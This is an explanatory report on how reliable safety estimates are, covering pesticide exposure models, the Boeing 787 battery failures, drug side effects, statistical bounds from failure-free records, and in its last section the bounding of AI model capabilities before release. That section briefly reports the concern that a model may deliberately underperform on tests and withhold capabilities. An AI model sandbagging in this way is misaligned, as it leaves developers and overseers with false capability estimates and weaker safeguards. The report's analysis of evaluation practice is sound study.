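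The same problem arises when researchers compare measurements with the limit instead of the prediction. Stehle and Ralf Schulz gathered 11,300 insecticide concentrations from 838 studies in 73 countries, and 52.4% were above limits taken from EU and US registration documents. But they counted only samples in which a laboratory had found and measured an insecticide. If 1,000 samples contain 50 detections and 26 are above the limit, the share is 52% of detections but 2.6% of samples. Stehle defends leaving out the other samples on the grounds that sampling at regular intervals usually misses the peaks. The data also come only from places that scientists chose to study, and about 90% of the world's cropland has no such data.

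Knauer (2016), in *Pesticides in surface waters*, gives a regulator's view from the Swiss Federal Office for Agriculture. Swiss cantons made 345,000 pesticide measurements between 2005 and 2012. Of the 60 substances with published limits, 44 never exceeded them, and the other 16 exceeded them at some sites. This is more reassuring than the global figure, but Knauer counted substances, included all kinds of pesticides and studied only one country.

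The limits themselves may be too high. Stehle reports that regional aquatic biodiversity is about 30% lower where pesticide concentrations equal the limit. Schriever and colleagues reply that such studies have trouble separating the effects of pesticides from those of wastewater, road runoff and changes to the stream bed. If Stehle is right, even perfectly accurate predictions of exposure would not be enough to protect the streams.

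### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 was expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. It carries two batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. A cell that overheats can vent, meaning it releases smoke and flammable liquid. It can also go into thermal runaway, in which the heat drives reactions that produce more heat.

Boeing required the probability that a battery would emit smoke to be below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the first failure in service, the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From this record Boeing estimated the rate of venting at about 1 in 10 million flight hours and concluded that the battery met the requirement, though the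 estimate left almost no margin.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another battery vented on a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures was

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

For rare, independent events with an expected number λ, the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ). With λ = 0.0052, this is about 0.0000135, or 1 in 74,000. If the predicted rate applies to each battery rather than each aircraft, λ doubles and the chance is about 1 in 19,000. Either way, an error in the estimate is a far more likely explanation than bad luck for the airlines.

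A record without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate only for the conditions in which the record was collected. GS Yuasa had judged the industrial cells' working conditions similar to those on an aircraft, where cells also undergo changes of altitude, but the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two. The NTSB accepts that GS Yuasa's method of calculation was normal practice for components under similar stress.

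The more serious mistake was Boeing's assumption that a short circuit inside a cell would cause only that cell to vent. In Boston, a short circuit in one cell spread to the other seven. Boeing had added protections against overcharging, which its analysis treated as the only known way to start a fire.

That assumption rested on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a battery. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The test battery was an early design, it was at the ordinary temperature of the aircraft's electronics bay, and its case was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft. After the failures, the NTSB and the Japan Transport Safety Board had the test repeated under other conditions:

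| Test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15 °C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB | 70 °C | No | Yes, to all cells |
| Japanese investigators | 70 °C | Yes | Yes |

Either heating the battery or grounding it was enough to make the failure spread, at least in these single trials. The 70 °C figure is the battery's maximum operating temperature, which Boeing had carried over from nickel-cadmium batteries. The NTSB found that the lithium-ion cells started to heat themselves at about 62 °C, so the permitted range included dangerous temperatures.

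The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the American 787s on the day of the second failure, and other countries did the same. In April 2013 the FAA let them fly again with a redesigned battery. Boeing had added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) records that in January 2014 a technician in the cockpit of a 787 at Narita airport saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. The redesigned battery could still fail, but the smoke was outside the aircraft.

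### Side effects of new drugs

Drug trials estimate common side effects well. If a drug causes nausea in a tenth of patients, a trial with 1,000 people taking it will produce about 100 cases. But a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not occurring in that trial, and would kill about 200 people if a million took the drug. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

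Trials can also miss a moderate increase in a common illness. Suppose 2% of patients would have a heart attack without a drug and 3% would have one with it. Among 500 patients on the drug, doctors would see about 15 heart attacks instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial without an alarming result therefore doesn't put a low upper bound on rare or delayed harm, and regulators don't usually claim that it does.

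Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had at least one safety event. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. Events were more frequent among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

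A new warning can change how doctors use a drug while its benefits still outweigh its risks, so these figures do not mean that the FDA was wrong about a third of the drugs. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of treatments for rare diseases, gives the example of Iclusig, whose sale stopped in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots, then resumed two months later for a narrow group of patients. The estimated risk had gone up but was still acceptable for those patients.

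The totals also depend on what researchers count. In the same study, 69% of the drugs had some safety-related change to their labels, but only 14.5% had a change of the most serious kind. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared four national regulators' responses to the same drugs. At least one regulator had issued a warning or recorded a withdrawal for 53 drugs, but all four had done so for only 17 of them.

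### Whether more margin would have helped

Extra margin works best when the size of the error is known. Knäbel and colleagues proposed multiplying the step 3 and step 4 predictions by about ten. Only 4% of the water samples exceeded the step 3 prediction by more than that factor, and 6.5% exceeded the step 4 prediction by as much, so the change would have met the 90% target. But the typical step 3 prediction, already more than ten times too high, would have become more than a hundred times too high, and harmless products would have failed. Only a better model could have separated those products from the dangerous ones, because the predictions did not rise and fall with the measurements.

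*Aquatic Exposure Predictions of Insecticide Field Concentrations Using a Multimedia Mass-Balance Model* tested a simpler model than FOCUS, with fewer inputs, on 466 measurements from European waters and found its predictions more protective than those of FOCUS. Regulators have begun to fix FOCUS itself. Schriever and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a single year was a weakness, and an EFSA working group has extended the simulation to 20 years of weather. A storm that comes on average one year in ten has a 10% chance of falling in a single simulated year and an 88% chance of falling at least once in 20.

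Adding margin to an estimate does little when the assessors have left out a pathway to harm. If Boeing had multiplied its predicted rate of venting by 100, the expected number of failures would have been 0.52, and two failures would have been unsurprising, with a chance of about one in ten. The battery would have missed Boeing's requirement, which might have forced a redesign. But the analysis would still have shown one cell venting smoke instead of eight cells and a fire, so the engineers might have improved the wrong part. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing used recommends extra caution in "either the analysis or the design" when engineers cannot justify a critical assumption. The steel enclosure adds that caution to the design, and it protects the aircraft even if nobody knows why a cell failed.

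For pesticides, the farmyard drain is a pathway of this kind. The amount that runs off when somebody rinses a sprayer in the yard has little to do with the dose permitted on the field, so lowering that dose would do little to reduce the runoff. Schriever and colleagues recommend better wastewater treatment instead.

An unrepresentative test is also hard to correct with a safety factor. The nail test gave only a yes or no, so there was no number to multiply. GS Yuasa could have found the error by repeating the test on several batteries of the final design, grounded and at the highest permitted temperature. In a drug trial, an assessor can at least calculate an upper bound on the rate of a reaction that no participant had. For a trial of ordinary size, that bound is so high that regulators would have to reject many useful drugs if they based approval on it, so they rely on warnings after approval.

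When people use a product outside the assumed conditions, a margin helps if the new conditions differ only in degree. A farmer who sprays twice the permitted amount roughly doubles the concentration in the ditch, and a factor of ten would cover that. A margin is much less certain to help if the new conditions introduce a different kind of failure, as the NTSB suspected they did when battery cells were moved from industrial sites to aircraft. If a drug was tested for six months, patients who take it for ten years may develop an illness that no trial patient had time to develop, and doubling the trial's side-effect rates would not reveal it.

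Several products can add up to a harmful exposure even if the risk estimate for each one is correct. *Prospective aquatic risk assessment for chemical mixtures in agricultural landscapes* describes a farm in eastern England that treated all 16 of its wheat fields with the same 13 active substances in one season. Regulators, however, assess single substances or ready-made mixtures. If each of the 13 reached 20% of its limit in a stream at the same time and their effects added up, the total would be 2.6 times the acceptable level. An assessor who expected 13 substances could allow for this with a larger safety margin, limiting each one to a thirteenth of its usual limit. That margin might not be enough for substances that strengthen each other's effects. Schriever and colleagues doubt that the problem is widespread, because monitoring suggests that a few older chemicals cause most of the combined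 toxicity in European waters.

### How long the errors took to find

| Estimate | Start | First contradiction | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS predictions | Scenarios completed in 2001 | 2012, after 11 years | University researchers using other scientists' field data |
| 787 battery | Approval of the aircraft in August 2011 | January 2013, after 16 months | Cleaners and a mechanic in Boston, then a flight crew in Japan |
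| Safety of new drugs | FDA approval | First safety event after a median of 4.2 years | Doctors, trial committees and manufacturers, among others |

The battery failures were discovered quickly because the smoke was obvious, and anyone could compare the failures with the predicted rate because airlines record every flight hour. But there had been earlier signs. In November 2006, the month of the nail test, a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented in another laboratory. The companies changed the battery's protections after each event, and the FAA knew of both, but the assumption that a short circuit would stay within one cell remained in place until the Boston failure.

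Drug harms are harder to recognise, because a heart attack looks the same whether or not a drug caused it. The median delay of 4.2 years, from Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), covers only the drugs that had an event by the end of the study. Some delays are much longer. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* lists a 13-year gap between the approval of the anaemia drug epoetin and a clinical report of deaths and tumour growth in cancer patients. An independent safety committee noticed the danger during a trial that the drug's maker had paid for, and stopped the trial.

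For pesticides, much of the evidence was available years before anyone used it. The field studies dated from 1995 to 2007, and in 2003 a specialist in exposure models called for monitoring designed to check the predictions. Knäbel and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared measurements with all four FOCUS steps on a large scale. Regulators required a prediction for every product, but nobody routinely checked those predictions against measurements from streams.

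## How much trouble-free operation confirms an estimate

As in drug trials, the true failure rate can be above zero even when no failures have been recorded. Statisticians therefore ask how high the rate could be before seeing no failures would be unlikely.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, which may be a patient, a flight or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them pass without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

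(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and

p ≈ 3/n

For a trial in which none of 1,000 patients has a fatal reaction, the limit is 3 in 1,000. The 59 simulated reactor accidents come from the same calculation, since 3/59 is about 5%. In the other direction, anyone who wants to show that a rate is below p needs about 3/p trials without a failure:

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running day and night |
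|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, so the 95% is the chance that the test would reject such a system. How likely a passing system is to be good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so that probability need not be 95%.

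Good systems can also fail the test. If the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 trials, a system that fails once in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Rates too low to test

Some requirements are as strict as the last row of the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known one, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But no manufacturer can test for the 3 billion hours needed to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical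 Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of prediction. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A system must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of running for another billion.

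Testing a program and fixing each fault as it appears provides less evidence of reliability than one might hope, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a military-style command and control program had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing. After 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054, less than four times as high. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

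Engineers can also run two programs written by separate teams and rely on at least one being right. If each fails once in 100,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10 billion. But an input that one program handles wrongly may well be handled wrongly by the other, and Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world. A good record with earlier products is also weak evidence unless there were many of them. For someone who starts with no other information, ten successes in ten attempts give a 92% chance that the next product succeeds.

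Structural engineers can load a beam far beyond what it will carry in use and, if it holds, infer that it will hold under a smaller load. Programmers mostly lack this option because software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, so there is often no equivalent of a heavier load.

Very reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in use over many years, and nobody has evidence of that kind before release. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even the international standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for safety-related software, states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

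### Driverless cars

Road deaths are frequent enough to bring the rule of three within reach. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43, a difference only just large enough to rule out luck.

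When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo's driverless cars had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles, less than a tenth of RAND's 275 million. Suppose a company's cars have driven 270 million.

That distance is enough to support a claim about injury crashes. If human drivers on the same roads would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 in all, and the company's cars had 49, that is 82% fewer. Allowing for chance, the true average for the company's cars could be anywhere from about 36 to 65, so the reduction would lie between 76% and 87%. The main doubts would be whether the human drivers faced the same streets and weather, whether both sides counted minor injuries the same way, and whether outsiders would get the same result as the company.

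A record of 270 million miles is very short for estimating the rate of deaths. Drivers at the 2013 average would have caused about three deaths over that distance. If the company's record contained no deaths, the 95% upper limit would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. With one death, it would be 1.76. Neither result would show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and showing that they are 100 times safer would require 27.5 billion miles without a death. The national average is also a poor standard for city taxis because it includes rural highways.

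Injury figures like these would make a lower death rate likely only if the cars avoid deadly crashes about as well as minor ones. A car that almost never bumps into others at junctions might still mishandle a rare situation at high speed. Developers of newer methods still consider it impractical to rely on mileage alone as evidence about such events. *CUBICS* (2026), for example, estimates failure probabilities separately for different situations and updates them as evidence accumulates.

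### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers review a car's design and run simulations before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can combine what they learn with the driving record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed record more likely. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

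When there are few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that people judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts, however, see few products and seldom learn their true failure rates.

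*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this system has no fault." Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

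Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown system has handled n demands (calls to act) without failure. The assessor is 90% confident that it has no fault but has no view about how often it would fail if it had one. What is the lowest justifiable chance that it will handle another n demands without failure?

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts the whole remaining 10% on a single failure probability, q. A faulty system would survive n demands with probability x = (1 − q)ⁿ, and 2n demands with probability x². The chance of another n successes, given the first n, is therefore

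R = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x) = (9 + x²) / (9 + x)

To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero:

2x(9 + x) − (9 + x²) = 0

x² + 18x − 9 = 0

x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487

At this point R = 2x ≈ 0.974, so the worst-case chance is 97.4%. The table shows what happens on either side of the minimum when n is 1,000:

| Failure probability q, if there is a fault | Chance that a faulty system passes the first 1,000 | Chance of another 1,000 without failure |
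|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 0.72 in 1,000 | 49% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99.1% |

A system that failed once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails once in 10,000 will probably complete the next 1,000 without failing. The dangerous fault is one with a failure rate between these, which has about an even chance of staying hidden in the first run and then appearing in the second.

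A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50%. The 97.4% is higher because of the 90% belief that there is no fault. If the assessor keeps that belief and spreads only the other 10% uniformly, the answer rises to 99.994%, which leaves a 1 in 18,000 chance of failure, compared with 1 in 38 for the worst prior. The uniform spread makes the assessor overconfident, even though it looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of its demands on average. Most systems that bad would fail almost immediately, so a short run without failures rules them out.

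The guarantee is weaker for predictions further ahead. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of another 100 without one is 99.6%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 92.7%. As the number of future demands grows, the chance falls towards 90%, the assessor's original confidence. If the assessor had started with only 50% confidence, the chance of another 1,000 would be 83%.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1) that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human death rate, where bad cars are hardest to tell from acceptable ones. To reach 95% confidence, the cars must drive far enough without a death that cars this bad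 would have only a 9/19, or 47%, chance of doing the same. That takes 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, it takes 476 million.

The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the initial belief, which itself needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, since engineers can verify those by established methods. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that data on how often a development method produces fault-free software are not widely available. The belief that software is completely free of faults is hard to defend when the software learns its behaviour from data.

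A single failure also changes the estimate far more than it would under the rule of three. It proves that the shutdown system has a fault, and since the assessor said nothing about how bad a fault could be, the worst-case chance of future success drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, its operator usually withdraws it until engineers have found the cause.

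An assessor who can say more about faulty systems avoids the drop to zero, but still needs a lot of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands it takes to reach a 99% chance that the next 46 succeed. In the conservative version, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

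| Failures so far | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |

The worst-case prior depends on the question. The prior that minimises the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands may be optimistic about the average failure rate, so an assessor who reuses it for another question can unknowingly produce an estimate that isn't conservative.

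### Widening use in stages

An assessment made before release may itself be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples, and argue that this doubt belongs in the risk figure. Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect in a workshop talk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% are much worse and have one in 100. The risk on a new type's first flight is then

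0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

This is 10,000 times the certified figure, but safe flights bring it down quickly. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk on the next one is at most about 1 in 25,000, whatever the accident rate in the bad 10%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this into a plan, which they call confidence bootstrapping, for releasing a new type of system. The operator starts with limited operation, and each safe period justifies a larger one. They explained in the 2021 version that nobody can show before extensive use that a driverless car matches a good human driver, but it may be possible to show that accidents are unlikely during the early phases.

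In the shutdown example, after 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is at most 2.6%. If those also go well, the chance of a failure in the next 2,000 is again at most 2.6%. Total demands can therefore double at each stage, growing from 1,000 to about a million in ten stages. The risks do not add up to 26%, because the chance that the system had a fault at all was only 10%.

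An operator who wants to keep the risk below 0.4% per stage can add only a tenth of the accumulated total each time, and needs 73 stages to reach the same total. The first stage has no earlier record, so its worst-case risk is the full 10%, and the operator has to limit the harm in some other way, for instance with a human driver ready to take over. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar arrangement, in which operators monitor a system after deployment and relax its restrictions as confidence grows.

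### When the system or its use changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. An update breaks that assumption, and Zhao and colleagues show how much depends on the assessor's confidence in the new version. Suppose that the old software has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
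|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor had strong reason to think the old version was very safe, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues get the same figures when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the record of that failure obsolete. The version in use then always has no catastrophic failures on its record, and ordinary estimates based on that record will be too optimistic. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run.

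The conditions of use matter as much as the system, as the 787's batteries showed. Suppose a program passes a million tests, of which 1% are difficult, and that 20% of demands in real use are difficult. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million. But the program has passed only 10,000 difficult tests, so it could fail on up to 3 difficult demands in 10,000. That would be 60 failures per million demands in real use, 20 times the apparent limit.

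Finally, the strength of a clean record depends on whether observers notice failures. If they detect only a fraction d of them, a clean record of n trials limits the true rate to 3/(dn). When they miss nine failures out of ten, a million apparently clean trials give the same limit as 100,000 trials with perfect detection. Delayed reports cause a similar problem in staged release, because the operator may double the number of users before the first complaints arrive.

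### When good results come in runs

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. A car that meets heavy fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a program whose memory has become corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it. Failures then come in clusters, with long periods without failure between them. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that even a slight suspicion of such clustering can eventually make a failure-free run lower confidence in the software's reliability.

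In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. A simplified version shows the effect by splitting the remaining 25% probability between two possibilities. There is a 20% chance that the system fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands and that its failures are independent. There is a 5% chance that it is just as unreliable but its failures cluster so strongly that a run which starts well continues without failure.

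| Failure-free demands | Worst-case confidence that the system is good enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

The failure-free record first rules out the unreliable system with independent failures. As it grows longer, it also becomes evidence against the good system, which should have failed about five times in 500,000 demands. Only the system with clustered failures could easily produce such a long run. Tests that are too easy or a checker that misses failures would produce the same pattern.

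The table shows the lowest confidence that these beliefs justify, and the system itself has not become more dangerous. A more optimistic assessor could suppose that the good system's failure rate is much lower than one in 100,000. Salako and Zhao also found that confidence does not collapse if the assessor allows that the system may have no faults, because a fault-free system would succeed any number of times. If the assessor gave a 75% probability to a fault-free system and 5% to the clustered system, confidence would level off at about 94%.

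More of the same testing cannot show whether a failure-free run reflects a reliable system or one whose failures come in clusters. Assessors can look for independent evidence, such as a design that resets the system between demands. A few isolated failures can sometimes make assessors more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against clustering and show that the tests can detect a failure.

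### When the records lack detail

Operators' logs often record that a failure happened but not its type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a monitor that either lets a driverless car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

Until there is a failure, it makes no difference whether the log records that the monitor missed a danger. After one failure, omitting this detail can make an assessment far too optimistic. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain the earlier confidence after a finite number of further successes. If the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, the worst case is more severe. The belief that the monitor was very reliable overall was compatible with its never missing a danger, and the failure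 has ruled that out. This leaves the possibility that the monitor is unreliable, and no number of later successes restores the worst-case confidence.

The assessor can avoid this by arguing from similar monitors that the rate of each kind of error could not have been below some tiny value. Recovery then becomes possible, but after a long clean record it can take about 1,000 times as many successes as one would calculate from the less detailed log. Here too, doubts about independence eventually drive the worst-case confidence towards zero if the failure-free run continues.

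Even a detailed log may not show whether the monitor was right. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation for which they must guess how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the resulting labels are correct, so errors in the labels would add uncertainty.

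## Bounding what an AI model can do before release

A developer has to give an AI model tasks to estimate the most it can do, because this limit can't be looked up like the maximum power of a transmitter. How many tasks the model completes depends partly on the prompts, tools and time that the testers provide.

### A score is a lower bound

If a model completes a task, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, whereas a developer who must decide whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound:

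measured score ≤ true capability ≤ measured score + elicitation gap

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the most that better elicitation could add to the model's test score. Its size is unknown because measuring it would require elicitation methods that testers don't yet have.

The gap can be large, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 on a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test puts a model into game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games are harmless, but they show the effect of the setup because ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, runs some models in two ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model, which determines what tools it can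 use and what it retains between requests. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that earlier work stays available.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Suppose a developer required stricter safeguards for any model scoring 85% or more. If the developer tested only with the standard harness, it would release GPT-6.2 Astra without those safeguards because the score was 14.7 points below the threshold, even though the same model exceeds the threshold with an adapter.

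The table adds an earlier OpenAI model, with figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and a Google DeepMind model that Faisal also covers:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The gap measured on one model can underestimate the gap on the next. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7-point gap to Gemini 4 Argon's standard score gives 79.5%, which is under the 85% threshold, but Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5%.

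The percentage may also measure something other than the ability that worries the developer. ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human moves / model moves)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that solved every level with 20% more moves than the human player would score (1/1.2)², or about 69%. If the developer is worried about whether a model can finish a task at all, 69% badly understates this model's ability, because it solved every level.

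A high score can overstate a model's ability if the testers did part of the work. In a test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% was a lower bound on what the model could do in that game with that help, but it did not indicate the model's skill at new games.

Models may also underperform deliberately. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Better tools would not necessarily reveal the capabilities a model withholds.

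Developers have tried four ways of getting from scores like these to an upper bound.

### Leaving a margin below the threshold

The cheapest way to bound what a model can do is to set the test threshold far below the level that would be dangerous. METR, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, drafted such a policy, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. The developer runs inexpensive tests and compares each score with a threshold "significantly below" the scores of human experts and of well-known models. If the model reaches any threshold, the developer has to begin much more thorough testing.

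One suggested test is ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols in biology. METR lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and leaves the threshold for the developer to fill in. Suppose a developer treats the experts' 79% as the dangerous level and sets the threshold at 45%. A model that scores 40% passes, and the developer can soundly conclude that it is below expert level as long as the elicitation gap is less than 39 points.

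The developer would have to guess whether a 39-point margin is enough. The differences in the ARC-AGI-3 table run from 30 to 48, but those figures don't carry over to separate multiple-choice questions, where memory between moves matters much less. The guess matters a great deal for a model just under the threshold and very little for a small model that scores barely above chance on everything. METR also concedes that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so a margin on the test may not correspond to a margin in the laboratory.

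Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes a different kind of margin, which has to last until the next assessment. Anthropic repeats its full assessment when a model has improved as much as it would with four times the computing power for training, or when six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning have accumulated. Because a model's capabilities can grow between full assessments, the assessors include headroom for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, though Anthropic admits that these are very difficult to estimate. If a model is just below a threshold, the company may allow less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards are ready.

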